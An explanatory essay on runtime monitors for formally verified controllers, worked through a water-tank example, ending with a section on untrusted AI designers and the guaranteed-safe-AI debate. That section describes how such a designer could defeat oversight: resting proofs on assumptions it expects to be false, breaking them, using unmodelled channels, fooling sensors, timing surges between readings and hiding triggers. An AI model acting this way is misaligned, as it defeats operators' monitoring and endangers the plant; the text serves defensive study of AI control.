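To handle rounding, the sandbox represents each real number by an *interval*, a lower and an upper value with the true number between them. For the tank, the limit of about 1.55 might become an interval from 1.5545 to 1.5546. A command passes only if its largest possible value is no more than 1.5545. When the comparison is uncertain, the sandbox uses the fail-safe command, which the proof always allows. Rounding can therefore cause an unnecessary intervention, but it can't let an unsafe command through.

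The intervals are proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, and the verified compiler CakeML then translates the sandbox into machine code. Bohrer and colleagues also built a separate proof checker for KeYmaera X's results, so an error in KeYmaera X alone can't produce a false safety theorem.

The team tried the method on a ground robot that must avoid obstacles. In the model, the robot may drive at up to its maximum speed V only if the obstacle is at least εV away, the farthest the robot can travel before its next decision. Otherwise it must stop. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project summary, the team tested the generated code on a robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi and in the AirSim simulator. Later work addressed a robot that follows a series of waypoints, and used a different logical foundation to make the method more robust and extend it to more kinds of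 model.

Bohrer and colleagues list what a user still has to trust, including the core of each of two proof systems (about 12,000 lines in total), the translation of definitions between them, a small handwritten parser, and the software that solves arithmetic problems. They also list the assumption that the untrusted controller can't write to the sandbox's memory. If the tank's controller could change the sandbox's copy of m to 12, the sandbox would approve an inflow of 4 at level 8. The guarantee therefore depends on a separate mechanism such as seL4's memory protection.

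An appraiser would need to measure the sandbox, its settings and the software that isolates it. The operators could then replace the controller inside the sandbox without a new safety proof, because the sandbox checks every command regardless of which program issued it.

### Requirements that need a deadline

A monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, such as "the tank never overflows." Rushby contrasts these with *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens, such as "the tank eventually refills." No finite record can show that this second property is false, because the tank might still refill later.

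A deadline lets a monitor check the requirement. For the Airbus that lost two engines while it still had plenty of fuel, Rushby suggests requiring the fuel pumps to activate at least once per hour. A monitor can report a violation as soon as an hour passes without any pumping. The aircraft's backup systems hadn't taken over because the two fuel computers indicated that they had not both failed. A check on the pumps would not have depended on what the computers reported about themselves.

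Adding a deadline doesn't ensure that the fail-safe controller can meet it. If the tank supplies cooling water, it must neither overflow nor run dry. Closing the inflow prevents an overflow but eventually leaves the tank empty. Someone has to prove that a fail-safe controller can meet both requirements, and the monitor has to switch to that controller early enough for it to do so.

### Unseen movements and unproved bounds

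A sensor that reads the level once per second gives no information about the time between readings. Suppose the sensor reads 8 and a faulty valve then lets in 5 units per second. The tank is full after 0.4 seconds and overflows for another 0.1 seconds. If the water then drains at 1 unit per second, the next reading is 9.5. A commanded inflow of 1.5 would give the same reading, so the monitor does not detect the overflow.

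More frequent readings would make this fault easier to detect but would still leave gaps between measurements. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a guarantee about those gaps requires a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without that limit, their monitors detect departures only at the moments of measurement, and the fail-safe response is a best effort.

The limit, d = 1.1, is also an assumption. It might come from the valve's data sheet or from tests, but neither proves that the inflow will never be 20 per cent too high. The monitor can detect a large enough excess after it has happened, but it can't confirm that the next cycle will stay within the bound, which the prediction monitor relies on. The monitor also measures only the average effect of a disturbance over a cycle, so it can't distinguish a brief surge from a small, steady excess that adds the same amount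 of water.

A looser bound makes a violation less likely but restricts the controller more. If d were 2 instead of 1.1, the largest allowed inflow at a reading of 8 would fall from 1.55 to about 0.86. A monitor that checks only a fixed bound also accepts every error within it, however often it occurs. If the environment model assigns probabilities to errors, the monitor needs statistical tests to check whether the observed errors fit those probabilities.

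Mitsch and Platzer suggest revising the model if violations are frequent. That is sensible when the model is too simple, but frequent violations may also mean that a valve is failing. Widening the bound would then suppress a correct alarm, so the operators should look for a physical cause first.

### Faulty sensors and the Boeing 777

The monitor's only information about the water comes from sensors. Mitsch and Platzer explain that uncertainty makes monitoring fundamentally harder because nobody can measure the true values, which determine whether the model is accurate. The monitor has to check the model indirectly, using how the readings change over time.

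Their extended tank model allows the tank to drain arbitrarily fast, since a leak can't cause an overflow, but this assumption can hide a sensor fault. If a sensor suddenly starts to read 0.5 too low, the drop in the reading looks the same as a leak, and the monitor accepts it. At a true level of 8.5, the sensor then shows 8, the controller may choose an inflow of 1.55, and in the worst case the level reaches 10.3. A limit on how fast the tank can leak would let the monitor catch a large sudden error, but a sensor that drifts by a tiny amount in each cycle could still pass every comparison.

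Some assumptions about sensors cannot be observed directly, such as the assumption on the Boeing 777 near Perth that at most one accelerometer was faulty. The tank could have the same problem if it had three level sensors and its proof assumed that at most one was faulty. Suppose two sensors read 6.5 and the third reads 8. A controller that follows the majority will use 6.5, which is correct if only the third sensor has failed. But if sediment has blocked the other two in the same way, the true level is 8. The simple rule would then allow an inflow of 3.5, and the level would reach 11.5 after one second. The three readings are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can determine whether the assumption is true.

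A model monitor can sometimes detect the consequences. If the accepted reading was 8 one second earlier and the drain removes at most 1 unit per second, a level of 6.5 is impossible in a model without leaks. But after a restart, the monitor may have no earlier reading to compare with. It can then check only that the first reading is in the permitted range, so it would accept 6.5, which is within that range.

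For assumptions like this, Rushby proposes looking for unusual behaviour. Engineers record how the system behaves during thorough testing and build a description of its normal behaviour. In operation, a monitor raises an alarm when the system departs from that description. Rushby advises against deriving the description from the program itself, because it would then include the program's mistaken assumption. At the tank, the tests might show that the three sensors never differ by more than 0.3. A difference of 1.5 would then raise an alarm, though it wouldn't show which sensors are wrong.

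Such an alarm may also just mean that the tests missed a harmless situation. If that is more likely, Rushby considers logging the event more suitable than starting a recovery. The tank's operators can be stricter, because closing the inflow prevents an overflow whichever sensors have failed. They can then measure the level with a separate instrument before they restart the controller. An autopilot needs motion data continuously, so detecting a disagreement doesn't give it a safe way to continue.

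## Statistical monitors for probabilistic models

ModelPlex derives its monitors from a proof that sets fixed limits, so each control cycle either passes or fails. Other proofs bound a probability. Suppose the water tank's supply pipe sometimes surges and adds extra water. The environment model gives a surge a 3 per cent chance in each cycle, and the proof concludes that the chance of an overflow within a year is below one in a thousand. A single surge is consistent with this model, but ten or more in a hundred cycles would be strong evidence against it, since the model gives that a chance of less than one in a thousand. The monitor therefore has to collect evidence over many cycles before it can raise an alarm.

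*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) checks the environment model by scoring its forecasts. "Alignment" here means how well a model fits the system it describes, and is unrelated to an AI's goals. At each step, the model predicts the next state, the monitor observes the actual one, and a *scoring rule* computes a number from the two.

### Scoring the predictions

The Brier score, one of the two rules they use, is:

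B(y, x) = Σ (y(x′) − 1[x′ = x])²

The sum covers every possible outcome x′, and y(x′) is its predicted probability. The term 1[x′ = x] equals 1 for the outcome x that occurred and 0 for all others. A prediction that assigns probability 1 to one outcome scores 0 if that outcome occurs and 2 if it doesn't.

In a cycle without a surge, the tank's model scores (0.97 − 1)² + (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0018. In a cycle with one, it scores (0.97 − 0)² + (0.03 − 1)² = 1.8818. If surges occur in 3 per cent of cycles, the expected score is 0.97 × 0.0018 + 0.03 × 1.8818, or about 0.058. If they occur in 6 per cent, it is about 0.115.

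The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities. But even the true probabilities can score badly if the system is hard to predict. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.5 on every toss. The operators should therefore compare the tank's average score with 0.058, the model's expected score if its probabilities are correct, rather than with zero.

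### One error probability for every moment

The observed average also varies by chance, so the monitor reports an interval around it. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value at one moment chosen in advance. A monitor looks after every step, and with enough looks an ordinary interval will eventually miss. Henzinger and colleagues instead use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. Each interval estimates the average expected score up to that moment. After t steps, it extends above and below the observed average by:

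εₜ = [√(2.13·N·g + 1.76·σ²·g²) + 1.33·σ·g] / t

g = 2 ln(π ln N / √6) + ln(2/δ)

Here σ is the range of the scoring rule, which is 2 for the Brier score. N is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it, with a minimum of 1. If the scores have variance 0.1, N is about 0.1t. Scores from a correct model of the tank have almost exactly this variance.

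With δ = 0.05 and 100 steps, N = 10 and g = 5.85, so the formula gives (19.1 + 15.6)/100, or about 0.35. The table compares the formula's widths with those of an ordinary interval.

| Steps | Confidence sequence | Ordinary 95% interval, valid at one moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.35 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | ±0.02 |
| 10,000 | ±0.015 | ±0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.0014 | ±0.0006 |

The formula comes from stitching, a technique developed in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). Stitching divides the run into epochs, each about 2.7 times as long as the one before, measured by N. The first epoch gets 61 per cent of the permitted error probability δ, the second 15 per cent, the third 7 per cent, and so on. The infinitely many shares add up to 100 per cent, so the total chance of error stays below δ however long the monitor runs.

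The printed formula fails when N is 1, because ln 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Replacing ln N with 1 + ln N fixes this by starting the count of epochs at one, and it widens the interval after 100 steps from 0.35 to 0.39.

Narrower intervals are possible. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) notes that stitched bounds are tighter in the very long run but tend to be looser at practical sample sizes. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, which provides the method's statistical foundations, Choe and Ramdas (2021) prefer a different bound by default for a similar reason. Neither bound assumes anything about how the system behaves over time, as long as the scores have a known range.

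If the tank's surges had doubled to 6 per cent by the first cycle, the interval would typically exclude 0.058 after about 1,800 cycles, or half an hour. A long run of normal cycles delays detection. If the doubling came after a million normal cycles, the average would take about 26,000 more cycles, or seven hours, to move far enough. The operators could restart the monitor at intervals, but they would have to allot each restart its own share of δ.

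### Comparing two models

In a complicated system, an average score means little without a baseline, so the *differential* monitor subtracts a reference model's score from the tested model's score at each step. When the interval for the average difference no longer includes zero, the monitor reports which model predicts better.

Henzinger and colleagues tested this on eight models from the benchmark collection of PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic systems. They used each original model as the real system and gave the monitor a corrupted copy. They ran every comparison five times, with 1,000 steps per run.

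One corruption inverted the probabilities, so that likely events became unlikely. After an average of 29 to 78 observations, the monitor ranked these copies below every reference, including one that gave every state the same probability. The other corruption added random noise of up to 0.05 to each probability. When comparing these noisy copies with the true model, the monitor rejected five after an average of 71 to 105 observations and reached no verdict on the other three within 1,000 steps.

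Those three are the smallest models, with 4, 4 and 13 states. Noise on every pair of states overwhelms the true probabilities in a model with hundreds of states, but makes each prediction only slightly wrong in a small one. The undecided cases are therefore closer to what operators would face with a carefully built model of a tank. Similarly, when Choe and Ramdas compared baseball forecasts from the site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 games, the odds emerged as the better forecaster only after about 10,000 games.

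The monitor runs quickly even when there are many possible outcomes. In a separate test with an artificial distribution over a million outcomes, one step took about 260 microseconds on a laptop processor, compared with 197 for ten outcomes. The monitor stores only three running numbers. It assumes that it can observe the system's true state, so a biased level sensor would corrupt the outcomes it scores.

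### Models that allow a range of probabilities

A model that puts the probability of a surge at exactly 3 per cent is almost certainly wrong, because nobody can learn an exact probability from a finite number of cycles. A monitor that tests for exact agreement may eventually raise an alarm over a harmless difference. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a *robust model*, which gives a set of possible distributions for each situation. The tank's model might allow any surge probability from 2 to 4 per cent. The real probability may change from cycle to cycle within that range, and the proof must cover every such case.

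The monitor accumulates evidence against the whole set by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a wealth of 1. Before each outcome, it fixes a payoff for every possibility, and afterwards it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for what happened. The payoffs must be *fair*, meaning their expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the set. If the real system fits the robust model, the expected wealth therefore never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm at a wealth of 20.

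For example, the operators might suspect that surges really occur in 8 per cent of cycles. The closest probability in the allowed set is 4 per cent. The monitor can divide one by the other, so that a surge pays 0.08/0.04 = 2 and a normal cycle pays 0.92/0.96, or about 0.958. At a real surge rate of 4 per cent, the expected payoff is exactly 1, and at lower rates it is less. At 8 per cent, the natural logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

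0.08 ln 2 + 0.92 ln 0.958 ≈ 0.016

per cycle. It reaches ln 20, which is about 3, after roughly 180 cycles, or three minutes.

Kurečka and colleagues proved that for sets bounded by finitely many linear limits, such as these intervals, any monitor that keeps its false-alarm probability below α can be replaced by a betting monitor that also does so and never raises its alarm later than the original monitor.

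Nobody knows the real probabilities in advance, so the monitor runs 300 different betting rules side by side and averages their wealth. An average of fair bets is still fair, so a bad rule can slow detection but can't increase the false-alarm probability. Each rule calculates its payoffs from *features*, which are facts about the situation such as the predicted probability or the position of a robot.

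The features a monitor uses strongly affect how quickly it detects a mismatch between the model and the environment. In one example, an agent moves along a line of 13 cells. The model gives each intended move a 75 per cent chance of success but omits a wind that pushes the agent to the right. A monitor given the wind's exact effect would need about 130 steps to detect it. A monitor that learns separate probabilities for each cell and direction needs about 2,100, because it can't apply what it learns in one cell to the others. A monitor that uses only the prediction scores needs about 1,200, and one that also uses position needs about 350.

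The same example shows that a score-based monitor can't detect errors that cancel out on average. With the wind, moves to the right succeed 95 per cent of the time and moves to the left 55 per cent. If the agent chooses each direction half the time, the overall success rate is 75 per cent, as the model predicts, even though every individual prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points. In the tank example, surges in 6 per cent of cycles by day and none at night would likewise produce the expected average of 0.058 over a full day.

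The experiments covered 925 combinations of system, corruption and model type (robust or exact), with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each. In all 148 combinations where the model was correct, fewer than 5 per cent of runs ended in a false alarm. Kurečka and colleagues measured detection only on runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the real probabilities raised an alarm, so the results exclude misfits too slight for that monitor to detect. Their monitor missed 5.0 per cent of these runs. A score-based monitor missed 15.8 per cent, and one that learned each state's probabilities separately missed 21.5 per cent. They had adapted the score-based monitor from a method that Henzinger and colleagues designed to estimate a score, not to test a model.

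### Testing the condition that the proof uses

A model can be wrong in ways that don't affect the proof. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) applies the same betting method directly to a condition in the proof. Many proofs about random systems rely on a *supermartingale certificate*, a function of the system's state whose expected value must fall by at least a stated amount, or rise by no more than a stated amount, at each step. For a robot moving towards a target, the function could be its distance from the target. The robot can slip backwards without violating the condition, as long as its expected distance still falls by the required amount at each step. The monitor bets that the change will exceed the limit, so its wealth tends to grow only if the certificate's condition fails.

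They also bound the time to detection. Suppose that the monitor's normalised scores never exceed 1 and that the violation gives each an expected value of at least ε, a measure of its size here and not the tank's control interval. A monitor that puts all its starting wealth on a constant stake of ε/2 then raises an alarm within

(8/ε²) ln(1/(δγ))

steps with probability at least 1 − γ. With δ and γ both 0.05, a violation of size 0.1 takes at most about 4,800 steps, or 80 minutes at the tank. A violation of size 0.01 may take 480,000, or five and a half days. Making the violation ten times smaller makes the guaranteed wait a hundred times longer.

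The benchmarks also show that the monitor can miss violations of the condition. In one called Tanks, the condition failed in a median of 5.5 per cent of observations, and none of the three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in any of 50 runs. When it failed in 11 per cent, the version that gives more weight to observations from similar states detected the violation in 34 of 50 runs, after a median of 28,507 observations. The other two versions still detected none. In another benchmark, a controller lost 5 per cent of its strength, which violated the condition at every step, and each version missed the violation in more than half the runs.

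### Rare failures

All these violations happened repeatedly. A controller could instead behave as predicted in 999,999 cycles out of a million and open the valve fully in the remaining one, which can be enough to flood the tank. The Brier score can't exceed 2, so the bad cycle raises the average by at most 2/1,000,000. After a million cycles the interval is ±0.0014, so it would take roughly 700 such cycles to move the average outside it.

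The *weighted* version of alignment monitoring is meant to emphasize more important events. The monitor multiplies each score by the importance of the current state and of the outcome. Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated it on a small model in which the system never leaves a group of safe states. The real system can leave the group, and then it eventually reaches an unsafe state. They gave full weight to transitions out of the group and a weight of 0.05 to other outcomes. In their example run, the weighted monitor detected the mismatch earlier than the ordinary one, although its interval narrowed more slowly.

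The tank's operators could give full weight to cycles that start above level 9 and none to the rest. This removes the ordinary variation that hides a rare failure. But the interval formula also contains terms that don't shrink with the variance, and a single score can't outweigh them. Even if the model predicted every other weighted cycle perfectly, the monitor would need nearly 40 of the worst possible scores, compared with 700 failures without weighting.

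A monitor can do better by betting on one particular outcome. Suppose "valve fully open above level 9" has a probability of one in a billion per cycle under the model, and the monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a millionth of its current wealth on that event each cycle. After a million normal cycles, it still has about 0.37. If the event then happens once, a fair payoff multiplies the wealth by about 1,000, to roughly 370, which is above the alarm threshold of 20. If the event has probability zero under the model, the monitor can raise an alarm the first time it happens without using statistics, much as an exact monitor would.

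Both the weights and the bet require someone to name the dangerous event beforehand and make sure the monitor can observe it. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to derive the weights from a specification. If the valve opens fully only after a certain sequence of messages, and the monitor's description of the state leaves out messages, no choice of weights will single out that sequence. Kurečka and colleagues didn't test such cases, because they raised the smallest probabilities in their corrupted models to about one in a thousand.

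Even if the monitor's list includes the right event, the alarm comes after the valve has opened. Until then, the operators have only a clean record, from which they can infer little about rare failures. If an event has probability 3/n in each cycle, the chance of not seeing it in n cycles is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5 per cent. A million clean cycles, which take eleven and a half days, therefore rule out only failure rates above three in a million at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, there would still be a flood about every four days. The calculation also assumes that later cycles resemble the recorded ones, which would be false if the controller's designer had chosen the trigger deliberately.

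## What changes when the designer is an untrusted AI

A controller that behaves normally for a million cycles and then opens the valve fully may have a rare defect, or its designer may have planned this. Configuration checks, attestation and monitors are mostly designed for assumptions that are false because of an accident or an outsider's attack. But an AI that designs both the controller and its proof can choose which assumptions the proof needs. The proof can be valid and pass the proof checker even if the AI expects one of those assumptions to be false.

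### Chance and choice

If a proof needs twenty assumptions and each has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20 × 1 = 20 per cent, even if the assumptions tend to fail together. The operators can therefore be at least 80 per cent confident that all of them hold. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar calculation for an environment model that may go wrong over time. If the chance of an error is at most p in each of n steps, a property proved in the model should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ.

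The 1 per cent figure might come from experience, for example because one valve in a hundred exceeds its rated flow. It applies to an assumption that someone chose without knowing whether it was true. Suppose instead that the designer could build a valid proof on any of 200 assumptions, each false at 1 per cent of sites independently of the others, and can find out which are false. At least one will be false at 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, of sites. The designer needs only one false assumption, so the operators' confidence should fall from 80 per cent to about 13 per cent, even though every assumption in the proof still looks 99 per cent reliable.

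If people fix the twenty assumptions before the designer starts work, the designer may still discover that one is false, but it can't add a false one to the list. The 80 per cent bound then applies again whatever the designer intends, as long as the artifact can't make an assumption false after installation.

A designer can also make a false assumption more harmful. A valve that lets in too much water may do no harm under a controller that rarely fills the tank above level 9. But a designer that knows about the fault can write a controller that always fills the tank as fast and as far as the proof allows.

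### Relying on an assumption that it expects to be false

The crudest way for an untrusted AI designer to cheat is to assume what it was supposed to prove. Verification languages need a way to state facts about hardware and surroundings without proof, and *TLA-Verus* (2026) warns that an AI can misuse it to make a proof empty. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes a software check that can catch this by comparing the assumptions in a program before and after the AI has worked on it. The grading program in *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, restores everything outside the region that the agent may edit, which undoes any weakening of the specification. It then lists the axioms behind each theorem and accepts only the three that are standard in Lean, the proof language.

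These checks can enforce a list of assumptions, but they can't show that the assumptions are true of a particular tank. Suppose the list includes a flow error of at most q = 0.1, which most engineers would find reasonable, but the designer has seen maintenance records suggesting that this valve's error is 0.5. The settings file contains the right q and the quote contains the right hashes, so both checks pass. A model monitor can detect the excess error, but only after the water has risen. If nobody can observe whether an assumption is false, as with "at most one of the three level sensors is faulty", there may be no runtime check for it.

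The best protection is for people to settle the assumptions and test them at the site before requesting the artifact. If the designer reports that it can't finish the proof without another assumption, someone else should gather the evidence for that assumption. A designer that can keep asking until the operators agree is again choosing from 200. Withholding information also helps, because a designer that receives the tank's dimensions but not its maintenance records has less to base a choice on.

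In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) examine what security proofs leave out and distinguish three kinds of assumption. Environmental assumptions cover settings and deployment, which the operators control. Attack-model assumptions describe what an attacker can do. Domain hypotheses include the assumption that hardware works as specified. Murray and van Oorschot warn of a moral hazard in the attack model, because assuming a weaker attacker makes the proof easier. An AI designer could describe every outside attacker in detail and omit the possibility that the artifact itself is hostile.

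Environmental assumptions carry a different risk because operators have to act on them. For example, seL4's proof about information flow requires them to disable delivery of device interrupts to programs. Murray and van Oorschot point out that changes made for a proof may not stop real attacks, and may even introduce weaknesses the proof doesn't cover. Suppose the tank's designer reports that its timing proof works only with the independent watchdog switched off. This may be true, but operators who comply remove a defence at the request of the party they don't trust. They should reject the artifact and ask for one that works with the watchdog on.

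### Making an assumption false

An artifact can also break an assumption of its own proof. A controller that snaps a valve open and shut can cause a pressure surge in the pipe. If the surge pushes the flow error above q, the theorem no longer bounds the controller's behavior.

Researchers have encountered this problem without any hostile designer, in work on *reactive synthesis*, where software builds a controller automatically from a specification. The usual goal is a controller that satisfies:

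assumptions → guarantees

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that a system can satisfy this formula by forcing its environment to violate the assumptions. The paper therefore says the system should also let or help the environment meet the assumptions where possible. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) includes this cooperation in a ranked list of goals, with correctness first.

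It is hard to rely on cooperation when nobody trusts the designer. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) studies a stricter condition, calling an assumption *ensurable* if no strategy of the controller can make it false. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a related check that computes the positions from which a system can falsify its own safety assumptions. Operators could run such a check on their list of assumptions and remove or rewrite any that the controller can make false.

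However, both the definition and the check depend on the environment model. If the model treats the flow error as unrelated to the valve's movements, the bound on q will look ensurable even though the real pipe can still surge.

### Acting through a channel that the model omits

The tank's environment model contains a level, a flow and a clock. The real controller also wears the valve, draws current, warms its cabinet and sends messages to a log. The proof limits none of these effects. A controller could obey the flow rule in every cycle while making thousands of tiny valve movements, until the seal wears out and the valve no longer closes.

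Honest experts overlook such channels too. Murray and van Oorschot recount that the proof about information flow in seL4 took 3.5 person-years and was complete in November 2012. Its developers warned that it might miss a channel through hardware state that the kernel never reads. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found one on the same ARM platform the proof covered. The kernel didn't clear a small piece of processor state when switching between programs, so two programs it was supposed to isolate could in principle signal to each other. The hardware model omitted this state because the kernel never used it. The developers later worked on a further proof, with a more detailed processor model, to look for similar omissions.

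A hostile designer needs to find only one relevant channel that the model's writers missed. The proof checker and the appraiser won't detect an attack through that channel, because the proof is valid and the system is running the approved code. A model monitor can detect the attack only if the attack affects something the monitor measures. For example, the monitor would eventually detect a worn seal as extra inflow, but it would miss a message hidden in the controller's log, because the message doesn't change the water level.

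Physical restrictions work better because they don't depend on the model. The valve's motor can have its own limit on movements per minute, and the log can go to a computer connected to nothing else. The artifact's designer should have no part in deciding which restrictions are necessary. Before the artifact arrives, engineers who know the plant can install a test program in its place and try to disturb the tank in ways the model doesn't predict.

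### Influencing the sensors that feed the monitor

Suppose the tank has an ultrasonic level sensor, which foam on the water can disturb. A controller might discover, or its designer might know, that a certain filling pattern produces foam and makes the sensor read 0.5 too low. Every command would still obey the rule for the level shown, and the monitor would compare one false reading with another.

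As with a second processor, a second sensor helps most if its errors are independent of the first one's. If both are ultrasonic, foam affects both, and the artifact can produce foam at any time. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank is a better choice because foam has little effect on it. A wider error bound in the flow rule also helps. At a reading of 8, allowing for a sensor error of 1 instead of 0.2 reduces the largest inflow from 1.7 to 0.9, but the tank then stays safe for errors up to 1, however the artifact produces them.

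An artifact that could cause surges could also time them to fall between sensor readings. A surge like the earlier one, which floods the tank unnoticed between readings of 8 and 9.5, would be an unlikely coincidence if it were accidental.

An extra reading at a random moment in each second makes this much harder. If the monitor tolerates a difference of 0.4 and the sensor reads correctly, the extra reading would reveal the surge in about 73 per cent of such cycles. The chance that three surges in a row escape detection is about 2 per cent, but the first one would already have flooded the tank. The random times must come from a separate device that the artifact can't read.

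Statistical monitors have a similar weakness, because they can miss errors that cancel out on average. If surges occur only by day for natural reasons, engineers might be able to find the cause, but an artifact that can trigger surges could invent a new pattern to evade each statistic it knew about. Operators should therefore keep the monitor's features and betting rules secret from the designer and rely on fixed bounds for anything the artifact can influence.

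### Supplying the model, the reference values or the monitor

If the designer writes the environment model and wrongly gives the tank a capacity of 12, the other checks rely on the same wrong number. The proof is valid for a 12-unit tank, the monitor derived from the model is provably correct for one, and the deployed settings match the proof. A float switch that the operators install at the real tank's rim would reveal the mistake, because its position doesn't depend on anything the designer wrote.

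An untrusted designer can also compromise reference values and monitors. It can supply the hash of a different program as the expected hash, or leave a condition out of a monitor it writes.

| Item | Who supplies it | What the designer may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, assumptions and environment model | Engineers who know the plant | Suggestions, which the engineers test |
| Artifact and proof | The designer | Anything that the proof checker accepts |
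| Reference hash | A team that compiles the proved source itself | Nothing |
| Monitor | A proved tool, working from the engineers' model | Nothing |
| Sensors and clock for the monitor | Engineers, using separate equipment | Nothing |

The engineers can hold the designer's suggestions about the environment model to different standards. Adding a disturbance makes the proof cover more cases, but it also makes the controller slower and the monitor less sensitive. If the designer proposes removing a disturbance or tightening a bound, someone else must first show that the change is justified.

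Giving the model to a second AI doesn't guarantee independence. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes an experiment in which one language model wrote a formal condition for who was eligible for a clinical trial, and another was supposed to work out the condition separately and write a program for it. In one case, the second model's program called the first model's condition, so the verification tool confirmed that the two agreed. Removing that case reduced the rate of agreement in that set-up from 14.3 to 13.2 per cent. An audit of the program's structure caught the shortcut, but it would not have caught two models that had learned the same mistake or had a reason to cooperate.

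People can check a model themselves only if it is small enough to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal methods, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. The processor model behind a related proof has about 7,000 lines. In a model of that size, an untrusted designer could include a false assumption that reviewers miss even though they can read every line. This is a good reason to prefer a short model with generous error bounds over a long and precise one.

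### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use this kind of arrangement for powerful AI systems in general. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A world model (the environment model) describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A third component proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The AI can remain a black box, because the proof can be about its outputs.

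Critics object that most of the difficulty lies in meeting this requirement. Andrew Dickson, quoted in Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that any guarantee will apply only to a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. Dickson's example is a Mars lander with formally verified software. The proof covered defects in the code, but not the landing or a short circuit in the computer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why people think it won't.

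Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world and that this one at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage when the assumptions are few and people chose them, but much less of one when the AI wrote them, because an explicit assumption in a 7,000-line model may be as hard to notice as an unstated one.

The more specific replies also need testing against a designer that looks for gaps.

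Ammann argues that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. It can put a limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, and it can allow a set of behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. This argument holds up well for quantities that the model includes. If a proof covers every flow error up to 0.5, a designer gains nothing by arranging for the error to be exactly 0.5. A probability gives no such protection if the artifact can influence the event. But no bound on the flow, however wide, covers a channel that is missing from the model. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's post, also doubts that anyone can build models that are both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. Engineers plainly can for a tank, but neither Ammann nor Hatfield-Dodds shows how to do it for a system that talks to people.

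**Monitoring and fallback.** Ammann and Dalrymple et al. both propose monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second claim is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. Still, an alarm that comes after something has gone wrong is weak protection against a designer that needs to succeed only once.

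A stronger version, *black-box simplex*, which Ammann recommends, checks each command beforehand and accepts it only if the backup controller could still recover afterwards. With the valve that takes 0.2 seconds to close, the system would accept an inflow f at level 8 only if 8 + 1.2f ≤ 10, so f could be at most about 1.67. This check doesn't depend on the controller's intentions, but it does depend on the level reading and the valve's ability to close.

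Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. If the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any day, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 days and about a 99 per cent chance of lasting 10. But ten 10-day periods carry the same total risk as one 100-day period unless the renewal checks find a problem. The checks can find a worn valve or a changed setting. They are less likely to find a trigger that the designer hid in the code, and the tank can overflow within a second of approval. Renewal does help against a trigger that counts a million one-second cycles if the operators also erase the controller's memory every 10 days, because the count takes about eleven and a half days.

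Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann's answer is to combine cryptographic authentication with trustworthy hardware. Attestation can confirm that the software a machine has loaded matches the proof, as long as nobody can forge its quotes, but it can't confirm this for the valve or the tank.

Ammann, who defends the proposal, considers it suitable for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids, but not for chatbots. Ammann also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. If such systems are excluded, existing science can describe any channel a designer might use, so a careful team has some chance of finding it first. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of frontier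 AI to argue that it is important.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has since moved the main programme to test these ideas towards the narrower cases. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme redirected effort from one planned technical area to a more ambitious version of another, and that its first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explains that feedback comes faster in information technology, and that internet connections have exposed infrastructure such as water systems to attack. This seems a sensible place to start, because an environment model can match software and circuits more closely than it can match people or economies.

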